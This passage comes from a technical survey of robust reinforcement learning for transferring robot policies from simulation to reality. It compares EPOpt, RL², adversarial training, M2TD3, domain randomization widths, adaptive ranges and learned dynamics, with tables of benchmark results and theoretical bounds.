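A likelier cause is that A2C gets too few updates under EPOpt. EPOpt needs complete episodes before it can rank them, so with batches of 100 it can update the policy only 150 times in 15,000 episodes. Ordinary A2C updates every 5 to 15 steps and makes thousands of small changes over the same training. PPO also had only 150 batches under EPOpt, but it learns from each batch several times. Packer and colleagues tried larger learning rates for A2C with EPOpt, and it still failed.

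So EPOpt does not work well with every policy-gradient method, at least without more episodes. REINFORCE had already done worse than TRPO in the original experiments.

### RL², a policy with memory

EPOpt trains one fixed policy to work in every setting. *RL²* (2016) instead uses a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step and adjusts its behavior to the setting it is in.

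The network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that followed, and a signal for whether the episode has just ended. The physics stays the same for several episodes in a row, called a trial, and the network's internal state carries over between them. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the weights change slowly, over many trials, while the internal state changes quickly and lets the policy adapt within one. Because training rewards the whole trial, the policy earns more reward if it identifies early what kind of body it has.

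Packer and colleagues ran RL² in trials of two episodes and tested each policy on the second. On the hopper, it succeeded in almost no episodes with either PPO or A2C. It did well on the pendulum with A2C, scoring 99.82 on interpolation, but plain A2C scored 99.86 without any memory.

They also varied the trial length. For RL² with A2C, the average interpolation score was 65.19 with one episode per trial, 46.32 with two and 41.11 with five, so giving the policy more time to adapt usually made it worse. An ordinary recurrent network trained with A2C, without the extra inputs, scored 72.22.

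These numbers are better evidence of how hard the training was than of what memory can achieve. RL² often failed even on the fixed versions, where it had nothing to infer. PPO with an ordinary recurrent network also failed on most tasks, and its average default score fell from 78.22 to 26.51, so the recurrent network was probably much of the problem.

### Plain algorithms that trained on varied physics

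The abstract of Packer and colleagues' paper states that "vanilla" algorithms generalized better than specialized schemes such as EPOpt and RL². But the vanilla algorithms' interpolation scores also came from ensemble training, since they trained on the random version, where the physics changed at every reset. They maximized average return, as EPOpt does with ε = 1, so the comparison does not show that ensemble training is unhelpful.

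The study compares three ways of training on an ensemble of varied settings: maximizing average performance, maximizing performance in the worst tenth of cases, and adding memory. Packer and colleagues report that plain policies trained without an ensemble, on the fixed version of an environment, usually did significantly worse on the random version and worse still on the extreme one.

The main result also depends on counting every combination equally. EPOpt with PPO and a memoryless network beat plain PPO on all three averages, but the other EPOpt combinations hardly worked, and RL² was far behind. Simple ensemble training is more dependable across algorithms. Worst-case selection adds a further gain only when the algorithm can learn from the smaller batches that selection leaves.

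Rajeswaran and colleagues' hopper results for different values of ε fit this reading.

### An adversary that pushes the body

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* questioned whether anyone could list in advance every way a simulator might differ from the real world. Its method, RARL, keeps the physical parameters fixed and adds an opponent that pushes the body, on the idea that an error in the physics acts like an extra force. For example, too much friction resembles a force at the foot that opposes its motion.

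The opponent is a second neural network. It applies a force to the hopper's foot, or to the half-cheetah's torso and both feet. Its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, so it rises when the body slows down or falls. Training alternates between the policy and the opponent, improving one while the other stays fixed.

The opponent's strength plays a similar role to ε in EPOpt. If the opponent applies no force, the method reduces to ordinary training. A stronger opponent trains the policy for worse outcomes, but one that is too strong makes learning unstable or the task impossible. The opponents learned sensible tactics. On the hopper, for example, the opponent pushed against the direction of travel while the body was in the air and reduced the foot's grip while the foot was on the ground.

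The researchers trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points, far more than most studies of this kind. They used TRPO both for RARL and for the ordinary policies it competed with. The best policies scored as follows with no disturbance:

| Body | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker (two legs) | 5,418 | 5,854 |

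Training against an opponent (robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL) barely lowered the hopper's performance and improved that of the other two bodies. When the test friction differed from the training value, the ordinary policies' returns fell significantly, while the RARL policies' returns fell less. The same was true for most combinations of changed mass and friction on the hopper and the half-cheetah.

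All of these comparisons are with policies trained in one setting without an opponent. RARL was not compared with ensemble training, so the results show that training with pushes works better than training without them, but not that pushes can replace varied physics.

How badly ordinary policies fail also depends on how much the physics changes. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) multiplied the simulated bodies' masses and friction by constant factors, and had to use much larger factors than earlier work because standard reinforcement learning already coped with the smaller ones. In EPOpt, by contrast, ordinary hopper policies fell after slight changes in torso mass. Both findings can be true because the two papers used different algorithms and bodies.

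### An adversary that picks the physics

*Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (Tanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2022) introduces M2TD3, in which the opponent instead chooses the physical parameters, searching for the values where the policy does worst.

M2TD3 builds on TD3, an algorithm that reuses past experience. TD3 trains a critic, a network that predicts the return from a given state and action. In M2TD3 the critic also receives the physical parameters, so it can predict how the same action would turn out on a lighter body or a more slippery floor. The policy does not receive them.

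The software then changes the policy's weights to raise the predicted return and, at the same time, changes the chosen parameters to lower it. Because a policy may have several weak points, the software keeps five candidates for the worst setting and trains against whichever is currently worst. It replaces a candidate with a new random one if the candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. The simulated episodes cover the whole range at first and later concentrate around the candidates.

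Tanabe and colleagues argue that RARL's alternating scheme can fail to converge even in a simple game. Suppose one player picks x to raise y² − x² + 3xy, and the other picks y to lower it. The best reply to y is x = 1.5y, and the best reply to x is y = −1.5x. If the players take turns making their best replies, starting from y = 1, they get x = 1.5, y = −2.25, x = −3.4 and y = 5.1, moving further from the solution at zero each time. If both take small steps at the same time, they spiral in to zero. Stopping each phase of RARL early reduces the problem, but Tanabe and colleagues expect training to remain unstable because each side faces an opponent that keeps changing.

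Experiments comparing M2TD3 with domain randomization covered 19 tasks with one, two or three varying parameters, and each policy was trained ten times. Each test used an even grid with ten values per parameter, so a task with three parameters had 1,000 test settings. M2TD3 had a higher return than domain randomization in the worst setting on 13 of the 19 tasks. Domain randomization had the higher average return on 13 tasks.

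The clearest case for M2TD3 is a pole balanced on a cart, where the pole's mass varied:

| Pole with varying mass | Worst setting | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 318 | 932 |
| M2TD3 | 822 | 966 |

The domain-randomized policy did well with most poles but badly with the lightest ones, which were too small a part of the range to affect the average much. This resembles the block on ice, where the lightest block limited the gain.

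M2TD3 did worse than domain randomization when the range was narrow. On a hopper with a narrow range for a single parameter, its worst-setting return was 2,880, against 3,420 for domain randomization. On a half-cheetah with a narrow range, the figures were 5,270 and 6,760. In a narrow range, a policy that does well on average doesn't do very badly at any setting, so maximizing the average also protects the worst case. Searching for the worst setting then only makes training less stable.

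### Average and worst settings in the RRLS benchmark

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, compared these methods on common tasks, all built on TD3. Each task varied three physical parameters. Training lasted five million steps, and the results are averages over ten random seeds. The baseline was TD3 trained only at the standard values. These are the average returns over all test settings:

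| Training | Ant (four legs) | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | 2,600 | 2,351 | 733 | 2,965 |
| Domain randomization | 7,501 | 6,170 | 1,688 | 4,611 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 | 4,001 | 1,193 | 4,311 |
| RARL | 4,651 | 207 | 276 | 2,493 |

And these are the returns in the worst setting:

| Training | Ant (four legs) | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
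| One setting | −124 | −546 | 69 | 114 |
| Domain randomization | 20 | 2,211 | 245 | 1,318 |
| M2TD3 | 2,323 | 2,032 | 274 | 2,214 |
| RARL | 960 | −212 | 170 | 360 |

Domain randomization had the best average return on every body, 1.6 to 2.9 times that of training in one setting. This is the strongest evidence that the benefit of ensemble training extends beyond the hopper. These results also used TD3, a different kind of algorithm from EPOpt's original TRPO, so the benefit does not depend on TRPO.

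On the four-legged ant, the domain-randomized policy had an average return of 7,501 but returned only 20 in its worst setting. M2TD3 averaged about a quarter less but returned 2,323 in its worst setting. On the half-cheetah, domain randomization did at least as well as M2TD3 in the worst setting and much better on average. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that the half-cheetah balances well even when its mass or friction changes, so training for the worst case adds little.

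In the hopper's worst setting, M2TD3 scored 274 against 245, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Both scores mean the hopper fell early. Its friction and torso mass both ranged from 0.1 to 3.0, so the heaviest torso was 30 times the lightest, compared with three times in EPOpt. It may be impossible for any policy to control a hopper with almost no torso on a very slippery floor.

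The hopper's ranges also put the baseline at a disadvantage. The standard torso mass, 3.53, is above the tested range, so the policy trained in one setting was tested only on lighter torsos. Its low score reflects both the fragility of single-setting training and a test that excluded its training mass. The half-cheetah comparison doesn't have this problem, because all three of its standard values lie inside the ranges.

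Zouitine and colleagues also report scores on a scale where TD3 trained in one setting scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Averaged over these four bodies and a humanoid that has to stand up, domain randomization scores 1.68 on the average return and 0.52 in the worst setting. RARL scores −0.30 and 0.33, so it did somewhat better than TD3 in the worst setting but worse on average.

The scale can mislead when the two reference methods have similar returns. For the humanoid, TD3 returned 64,577 in its worst setting and M2TD3 returned 71,901. The difference of 7,324 is one unit on the scale, but it is smaller than M2TD3's standard deviation of 24,317. The humanoid still counts for a fifth of the overall score.

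M2TD3's average return was 7 percent below domain randomization's on the walker and 26 to 35 percent below on the other three bodies. In EPOpt, training on the worst tenth lowered the hopper's median return by only about 5 percent. The difference is probably due partly to M2TD3's much wider parameter ranges and partly to its goal, since it optimizes for the single worst setting and EPOpt for the worst tenth.

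### Newer benchmarks and algorithms

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 60 tasks in which researchers can disturb what the policy senses, the actions it takes or the physics. In one test, gravity for the ant varied between its normal value and about twice that, while the wind changed by up to 20 percent either way. In another, the lengths of the hopper's torso and foot changed. OMPO, a method designed to cope with changing dynamics, had significantly lower returns in these tests than in an undisturbed simulator.

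This result is less damaging than it sounds. An ant that weighs twice as much has a harder task, so some loss was unavoidable, and we can't tell how much from the undisturbed score. The physics also changed during training, whereas EPOpt redraws it from a fixed distribution for each episode. The benchmark did not include domain randomization, so we can't tell from it whether that method would have done better.

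In a separate test on the half-cheetah, Gu and colleagues added random noise to the policy's sensor readings or its actions. PPO's performance fell as the noise grew, and it fell faster when the policy had trained without noise than when it had trained with it. As in ensemble training, varied training conditions helped, although the variation was in the sensors and motors rather than in the body.

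*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on the choice of algorithm. Robotics researchers mostly use PPO, possibly because other algorithms behave less reliably with domain randomization. The paper tested this by training several algorithms without randomization and at four increasing widths of randomization, then evaluating them under changed physics. Randomization did not consistently favor any family of algorithms. Narrow randomization often improved on training in one setting, but the best width depended on both the task and the algorithm.

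Results on physical robots are mixed. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) reviews work in which policies trained with randomized mass, friction, damping and delay pushed objects on real hardware without further training. Randomizing both the physics and the camera images also let a 24-joint robot hand turn objects in its grasp. However, randomizing the physics was not enough for a four-legged robot in 2018. The researchers first had to improve the simulator's model of the motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

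## How wide should the training range be, and what if the target lies outside it?

Ensemble training prepares a policy for settings that resemble the ones it trained in, so a wider range can help when a robot's exact friction or motor strength is unknown. But widening the range can also make the policy worse at settings the narrower range already covered. For the block on ice, widening the range of masses from 5–7 to 1–11 nearly doubled the cost at mass 6.

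### Too narrow and too wide

A training range that is too narrow may leave out the target. If the range is too wide, the policy becomes slow and cautious, like the block's controller, and spends much of its practice on bodies unlike the target.

Cha and colleagues compared three widths on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 centimeters tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. They trained policies with domain randomization and measured how far the robot's forward speed strayed from the commanded speed. The table gives some of the ranges and the resulting root-mean-square error:

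| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each body part (multiple of standard value) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Forward-speed error (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

The reference error is identical to one from a MuJoCo test with every parameter at its standard value and a commanded speed of 0.8 meters per second, so all three errors probably come from that test. The narrow ranges did worst there, even though they concentrate training near the standard values. The policies had trained in Isaac Gym, which computes ground contacts differently, so no training setting matched the target exactly, and the narrow ranges gave the policies the least variation to prepare them for the difference.

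Cha and colleagues had already adjusted the reference ranges to balance robustness against accuracy, so it is not surprising that those ranges did best. They also widened all the parameter ranges together, so the effect of each parameter can't be separated. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed with the width of the ranges.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of caution. The robot, TRON 1, weighs about 19 kilograms and walks on two legs with point-like feet. One policy, trained with added loads of up to 20 kilograms and friction as low as 0.05, crouched deeply and walked on its knees, although the reward penalized both a low body and contact by anything other than the feet. The crouch kept the robot stable across the whole range, but the researchers counted it as a failure because the task called for upright walking.

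### Letting the range grow during training

Instead of choosing the ranges by hand, an experimenter can let them grow as the policy improves. OpenAI introduced one such method, automatic domain randomization, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Training begins in a single setting, with values measured on the physical robot. The software then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter at random, and one end of its current range.
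2. Run the policy with that parameter fixed at that end and the others drawn from their own ranges.
3. Once enough episodes have accumulated for that end, average their scores. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outward by a fixed step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inward.

Between these tests, the software runs ordinary training episodes, drawing every parameter at random from its range. For the robot hand, the score was the number of goals, such as turning one face of the cube, that it reached in an episode.

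For a hopper, the torso-mass range might start at exactly 6 and widen to 5.75–6.25, then further. If heavy torsos turned out to be harder than light ones, the upper end would stop growing first, and the final range might be 2 to 8. That range would reflect the bodies the policy can handle, which might not include the real one.

*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* criticizes this method for using too much data, since the original version spent half of its training time at the ends of the ranges. Its own method, DORAEMON, treats the width as an optimization problem:

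maximize the entropy of the source distribution, subject to a success rate of at least α

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The experimenter defines success, for example as reaching a minimum return, and sets the required success rate α. At each update, the software searches for the highest-entropy distribution that meets this rate and stays close to the current one.

It estimates the success rate under a new distribution from existing training episodes. If the new distribution would draw a torso mass of 8 three times as often as the old one, each success at mass 8 counts three times. This estimate can be too optimistic, so when the actual success rate falls below α, the software moves back to a nearby distribution with a higher estimated rate. The researchers found this step crucial for recovering performance after the range had grown too wide.

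A lower α can produce a policy that succeeds in more settings, because training can then cover a more varied set of them. In simulation, DORAEMON's policies solved standard tasks over a wider range of physics than policies trained with other forms of domain randomization. A DORAEMON policy also pushed a box with a real seven-joint arm, without being given the box's weight, center of mass or friction.

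With both methods, the designer chooses a success rule instead of the ranges, and a poor rule can make the policy too cautious again. If success for TRON 1 had meant only staying stable, the kneeling walk would have counted as success, and the ranges would have kept growing. Neither method uses data from the target, apart from the measurements used to set the robot hand's starting values.

### When the range has the wrong center

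Lowrey, Kolev and colleagues, in *Reinforcement learning for non-prehensile manipulation*, tested a range centered on the wrong value, using a physical machine. Three small robot arms, acting as fingers, pushed a cylinder along a moving target path. The cylinder weighed 0.34 kilograms. The researchers trained three policies in MuJoCo: one with the correct mass, one with a mass of 0.4, and one with masses drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.03. The table gives the cylinder's average distance from the target over 10 runs, always with the correct mass:

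| Mass used in training | In simulation | On the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 kg (correct) | 2.10 cm | 2.33 cm |
| 0.40 kg (wrong) | 2.65 cm | 3.40 cm |
| Varied around 0.40 kg | 2.15 cm | 2.52 cm |

On the real machine, training with a single wrong mass raised the error by 46 percent, but varying the mass around that same value raised it by only 8 percent. The variation helped even though the true mass was two standard deviations below the training mean, so only about 1 training episode in 44 used a mass that low.

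The wrong-mass policy was even worse than it looks from these percentages. The target path spiraled out to 4 centimeters from the start and then circled at that distance. A cylinder that never moved would have averaged somewhat less than 4 centimeters from the target, so an error of 3.4 centimeters may be no better than leaving the cylinder alone.

Lowrey and colleagues think the wrong-mass policy had overfitted to its simulator, although it was a linear rule that set each motor torque to a weighted sum of 36 measurements plus a constant. All three policies had also trained with small random shifts in the positions of the robot arms, so none had trained in a single simulator setting. The paper reports only averages, so the small difference between the policies trained with the correct mass and with varied masses could be due to chance.

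Another option is to correct a wrong simulator value instead of widening the range to cover it. Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, point out that a real robot may lie outside the randomized ranges. They adjusted a simulated motor until its motion matched recordings of a real one. Averaged over 10 runs on a real robot, a walking policy trained with the adjusted motor model traveled 46 percent farther and turned off course 75 percent less than one trained with the default model. The study did not compare the adjusted model with a wider range around the default one, so it doesn't show which approach works better.

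*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends that, for tasks that need precision, the important parameters be measured as accurately as practical and then randomized only over the range that remains uncertain. It also warns against drawing parameters in implausible combinations, which can teach the policy to handle physically impossible bodies.

### A parameter that never varied in training

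An experimenter may also leave a parameter out by mistake. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this by fixing the hopper's torso mass at 6 while varying friction, damping and armature as before. They trained a policy with ε = 0.1, then ran it at other torso masses. Unlike a policy trained with all four parameters fixed, it handled a broad range of masses, though the range was narrower than for a policy trained on varied masses. The paper reports these results only as curves, so the exact difference is hard to state.

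It may seem strange that practice with different friction and armature would help with a heavier torso. A derivation by Cha and colleagues suggests why. The joint torques that move a robot have to account for its inertia, for forces that depend on its speed, for gravity and for contact with the ground. Suppose that changing the physical parameters alters each of these terms and also alters the torque that the motors deliver. Moving all the changes to one side of the equation of motion gives

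standard dynamics = commanded torque + τ_DR

τ_DR = (change in motor torque) − (change in inertia × acceleration + change in speed-dependent forces + change in gravity + change in contact forces)

(The paper gives the motor term the opposite sign, which does not follow from its definitions.) The robot with altered physics therefore moves exactly as the standard robot would with an extra torque τ_DR at its joints.

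A simplified torso shows what this torque looks like. Treat the torso as a single mass of 6 + Δ at a height l above the hip, leaning at angle θ. Its equation of motion is

6l² · (angular acceleration) = 6gl · sin θ + hip torque + [Δgl · sin θ − Δl² · (angular acceleration)]

The extra mass Δ appears only in the brackets. The first term inside them is a torque that tips the torso over and grows with the lean. The second is a torque that resists acceleration.

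Armature also resists acceleration, so varying it during training exposes the policy to changes in the second term. Armature, damping and friction do not reproduce the first term, which comes from weight. This may explain why the fixed-mass hopper policy tolerated other masses but performed worse than one trained on them. Rajeswaran and colleagues did not test this explanation, and training on the worst tenth of episodes may also have contributed.

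### Forces the simulator cannot produce

The same derivation shows a limit of domain randomization. Whatever values the software draws, the simulator's equations fix the form of the extra torque. Suppose the real torso also has a spring at the hip that pulls it upright with 250 newton-meters of torque per radian of lean. If the torso has a mass of 6 kilograms centered 20 centimeters above the hip, the simulator would have to remove about 128 kilograms to imitate that spring by changing the mass.

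Cha and colleagues give two reasons for such gaps. Simulators don't always let users change every property during training, and contact softness is a common example. The simulators' formulas for motors and gears also leave out effects such as how friction changes at very low speeds.

Their remedy is to add torques and forces from a small, untrained neural network. The network turns the robot's state into extra joint torques of up to 50 newton-meters and pushes on the body of up to 80 newtons. The software draws new random weights for it at the start of each episode, so the policy has to cope with a different network each time. Only half of the simulated robots receive these disturbances, because the policy does not learn a proper gait if all of them do. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* had already used random networks in this way to represent physical effects missing from its simulator.

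Cha and colleagues compared three ways of training. The first was domain randomization with the reference ranges. The second added random forces that did not depend on the robot's state and also varied the motor strength. The third used the random networks and varied only the delay. Then they put springs of 250 newton-meters per radian at the joints of a simulated TOCABI, which none of the policies had met in training, and commanded it to walk at 0.8 meters per second. It averaged these speeds:

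| Training | Standard values | Highest joint damping and friction | Springs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random networks | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The random-network policy kept walking with the springs, though at less than half the commanded speed. Of the three policies trained with domain randomization, two collapsed and one made no progress.

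The domain-randomized policies were already slow without the springs, which makes the comparison less convincing because a stronger baseline might have lost less. Their speed error was only 0.201 meters per second in the earlier test at standard values. A robot that averages 0.42 meters per second when told to walk at 0.8 has an error of at least 0.38, so the two tests must have differed.

Another test ran 2,048 simulated robots for 20 seconds each at a commanded speed of 0.4 meters per second. These are the shares that succeeded:

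| Training | Ranges used for domain randomization | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random forces | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Random networks | 99.7% | 98.4% |

The random-network policy never trained with varied mass or friction, yet it did better than the domain-randomized policy even on that policy's training ranges. It is unclear how far outside those ranges the second column goes. The text describes a 10 percent expansion with friction between 0.7 and 1.3 times its standard value, which is inside the training range, but an appendix lists friction between 0.4 and 1.85.

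All three kinds of policy walked with similar accuracy on the physical robot in the laboratory. The researchers then added about 3 kilograms to each foot, mounted extra batteries on the body and had the robot cross a soft gym mat 6 centimeters thick. Every domain-randomized policy fell, the random-force policies gave mixed results, and every random-network policy succeeded. This evidence is modest because each method had only three training seeds, but it agrees with the simulated tests.

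With random networks, the experimenter still has to choose how wide the training range is. The limit of 50 newton-meters sets that width, just as the endpoints do for a mass range, and a much higher limit would probably make the policy cautious too.

### Moving the source distribution toward the target

If the experimenter can run a few episodes in the target, the data can show which settings are plausible. Rajeswaran and colleagues use Bayes' rule for this. In each round, EPOpt trains a policy on the current source distribution, runs it for one episode in the target, and gives more weight to settings that explain what happened:

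new probability of p ∝ old probability of p × product over all steps of Prob(next state | state, action, p)

Suppose that a block of unknown mass receives an impulse of 3, which changes its speed by 3 divided by the mass. The sensor reads a change of 0.58, with a typical error of 0.05. For three possible masses, the calculation goes as follows:

| Mass | Probability before | Predicted change in speed | How well it fits the reading (1 = perfectly) | Probability after |
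|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.003 | under 1% |
| 5 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 62% |
| 6 | 60% | 0.50 | 0.28 | 38% |

A second identical reading would raise the probability of mass 5 to about 85 percent. A hopper episode has up to 1,000 steps, so even one episode can rule out many settings.

EPOpt does this for a large sample of settings and fits a normal distribution to the weighted results. If the target is far from the old source distribution, EPOpt can't draw the sample from that distribution, because hardly any draws would land near the target. In this experiment, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew settings evenly across the whole space and adjusted the weights for the different sampling probabilities. This takes much more computation as the number of parameters grows. With ten values per parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations and four give 10,000.

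The EPOpt paper tested its method on a hopper whose torso mass and friction were far from the likely values in the source distribution. The policy's return passed 2,500 after 5 episodes in the target, and EPOpt found a good policy after 11. Eleven full episodes last less than a minute and a half. TRPO would need more than 20,000 episodes to do as well if it started from random weights and trained only in the target.

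That comparison counts only target episodes. EPOpt also used many simulated episodes, since it kept training as the source distribution changed. TRPO learned to hop from scratch. Starting it from the ensemble policy would have shown how much of the reduction in target episodes came from the Bayesian update and how much from the earlier training.

The target was also favorable because it was a MuJoCo hopper, and the method only had to find its mass and friction. If no setting in the family matches the target, the update concentrates on whichever setting fits least badly. For linear systems, Fujinami and colleagues have proved guarantees for training on a distribution fitted to target data.

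### Learning the target's physics from robot data

Dai and colleagues avoid the need for a matching setting by learning the target's dynamics with a neural network. The method has four steps:

1. Train a walking policy in a simulator with modest randomization, and at the same time train a network to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and actions.
2. Run 20 different versions of the policy on the real robot under the new conditions, for about 30 minutes in total.
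3. Adjust the prediction network to match these recordings.
4. Continue training the policy inside the prediction network, without using the robot again.

They tested it under two conditions outside the original training ranges. In one, TRON 1 carried 15 kilograms, about 80 percent of its own weight. In the other, it walked on a very slippery floor. The table gives results from MuJoCo, where each policy received a new speed command every 10 seconds. Success is the share of commands completed without a failure, averaged over three training seeds.

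| Method | Success with load | Speed error with load | Success on slippery floor | Speed error on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomization | 3% | 1.29 m/s | 54% | 0.52 m/s |
| Wide randomization | 0% (crouched) | – | 0% (crouched) | – |
| Wide randomization with memory | 70% | 0.44 m/s | 95% | 0.28 m/s |
| Simulator fitted to target data | 96% | 0.32 m/s | 0% | 1.07 m/s |
| Learned dynamics | 97% | 0.24 m/s | 99% | 0.27 m/s |

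The fitted simulator resembles EPOpt's Bayesian step, except that it keeps only the best estimate of the load and the friction instead of a distribution. With the load, it worked almost as well as learned dynamics, but it failed completely on the slippery floor, where the fit gave a friction of 0.89 and the true value was 0.25. The training simulator, Isaac Sim, handles contact differently from MuJoCo, which may have distorted the estimate. A distribution that included low friction might have been safer, since a policy trained on a single wrong estimate has the same weakness as Lowrey and colleagues' wrong-mass policy.

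As with the learned simulator of the ANYmal robot, a policy can exploit the network's mistakes. When Dai and colleagues trained the network on recordings of a single policy, it predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed at once in the conventional simulator. More varied recordings reduced the problem. With 40,000 steps of data in each case, the final score was 0.15 with recordings from one policy, 0.42 with 50 policies, and 0.90 with 320.

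The length of each simulated run inside the network mattered as well. These are success rates in a separate simulated test:

| Length of each run | With load | On slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (0.2 seconds) | 91% | 87% |
| 100 steps (2 seconds) | 97% | 94% |
| 1,000 steps (20 seconds) | 71% | 13% |

The collapse at 1,000 steps is what we would expect from the simulation lemma. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever several copies of the network's output layer disagreed. On the slippery floor, a moderate penalty raised success from 78 to 94 percent, but a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 60 percent.

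On the physical robot, the original policy failed every trial under both conditions. After adaptation, the robot succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oiled plastic. Five trials per condition are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but the improvement is clear.

The method needs about 30 minutes of robot time, compared with EPOpt's minute and a half of simulated hopping, because it has to learn much more than two numbers. Collecting the data can also be risky, since the robot walks with policies that have not yet adapted to the new conditions. Dai and colleagues name safer data collection as future work. The adapted policy is again specialized to one condition. The team tested it only under that condition, so how the robot would walk once the load was removed is unknown.

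## Must the policy work out which setting it is in?

Adjusting the source distribution brings training closer to the target before the finished policy runs. A policy could also learn about the target while it runs. For example, a hopper's response to its first few torques depends on its mass. EPOpt's policy can't learn this way because it has no memory. For the block on ice, remembering one push lowered the worst cost only from 1.33 to 1.25, but memory helps much more in some other problems.

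### A hidden mass makes the problem partially observable

If the physics never changes, the hopper's current positions and velocities are all the policy needs to choose its torques, so remembering earlier states doesn't help. In ensemble training, the next state also depends on the mass, which the policy cannot see, so the problem is partially observable. Because the simulator draws the mass at the start of each episode and then keeps it fixed, the problem is more specifically a latent Markov decision process.

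Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, show that the same structure arises whenever a policy trains on a limited set of examples. They illustrate it with a guessing game in which a program names the garment in a picture. A correct answer ends the episode. After a wrong one, the program loses a point and guesses again about the same picture. A standard learning algorithm produced a policy that gave the same answer at every step, so if its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated the mistake until the episode ended.

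Suppose that a picture is a shirt with probability 80 percent and a coat with probability 20 percent, and that the program gets 20 guesses. Three policies would score as follows:

| Policy | Average return |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | −4 |
| Guess at random each time, "shirt" two times in three | −0.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | −0.2 |

The third policy needs memory to record that it has already tried "shirt". The second is the best policy without memory. Ghosh and colleagues derive that it should try each answer in proportion to the square root of that answer's probability.

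They conclude that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty generally uses memory, and that the best memoryless policy may have to act at random. They also prove that the best policy may choose actions that are ideal in none of the possible settings. The block's compromise gain of 4.2 is an example, because the ideal gains were 3, 6 and 9.

Randomness works poorly in place of memory on a hopper, because a wrong torque can lose the reward from the rest of the episode, while a wrong guess in the game loses only one point. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that general-purpose randomness, which doesn't depend on what is uncertain, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

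Memory is unnecessary if one memoryless policy is the best in every setting. The EPOpt hopper may come close to this case, since one memoryless policy worked at every torso mass from 3 to 9. A policy with memory might still have moved faster.

### Two settings that no memoryless linear rule can handle

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a very small example in which memory is essential:

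next error = a · error + push, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

Without a push, each step multiplies the error by a, which is 1.1 in the first system and −1.1 in the second. The error grows by 10 percent per step in both systems, and in the second it also changes sign every time. If the push is k times the current error, each step multiplies the error by a + k, so the error shrinks only if a + k is between −1 and 1. That requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1 in the first system and between 0.1 and 2.1 in the second, so no single k works for both.

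A push of −0.21 times the previous error works for both systems. To shrink the error, the push has to oppose a times the current error, and the sign of that product depends on a. The current error is roughly a times the previous one, so the product is about a² times the previous error, and a² is 1.21 in both systems. If the error starts at 1, its size goes 1.10, 1.00, 0.87, 0.75, 0.64 and keeps falling by about 15 percent per step.

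This controller never determines which system it is in. It applies the same rule to both, so memory can help without identifying the setting.

### How much can an ensemble policy lose?

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, compare the ensemble-trained policy with one designed for the true setting. They define the gap as

gap = best possible return in the true setting − the ensemble policy's return there

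If the best hopper policy for a torso mass of 8 returns 3,400 and the ensemble policy returns 3,100 at that mass, the gap is 300.

The analysis assumes that there are M equally likely candidate settings and that training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies, including those with memory. Each step earns at most 1, so the gap over H steps is at most H. D is a limit on the average time it takes to get from any state to any other by the best route, and S is the number of states. The bounds hold up to a constant factor:

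| Case | Gap |
|---|---|
| Every two settings differ by at least δ in their next-state probabilities, for some state and action | at most D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ |
| Settings may be almost alike | at most D · √(M³ · H · log(MH)) |
| Hardest set of settings, for any policy | at least √(D · M · H) |

If the settings are distinguishable, the gap grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, so it is slightly larger in a much longer episode. If they are not, an episode 100 times as long has a gap about 10 times as large, so the loss per step is about a tenth as large. The last row shows that, in the worst case, no policy can make the gap grow more slowly with H than this. The upper and lower bounds differ in how they depend on M.

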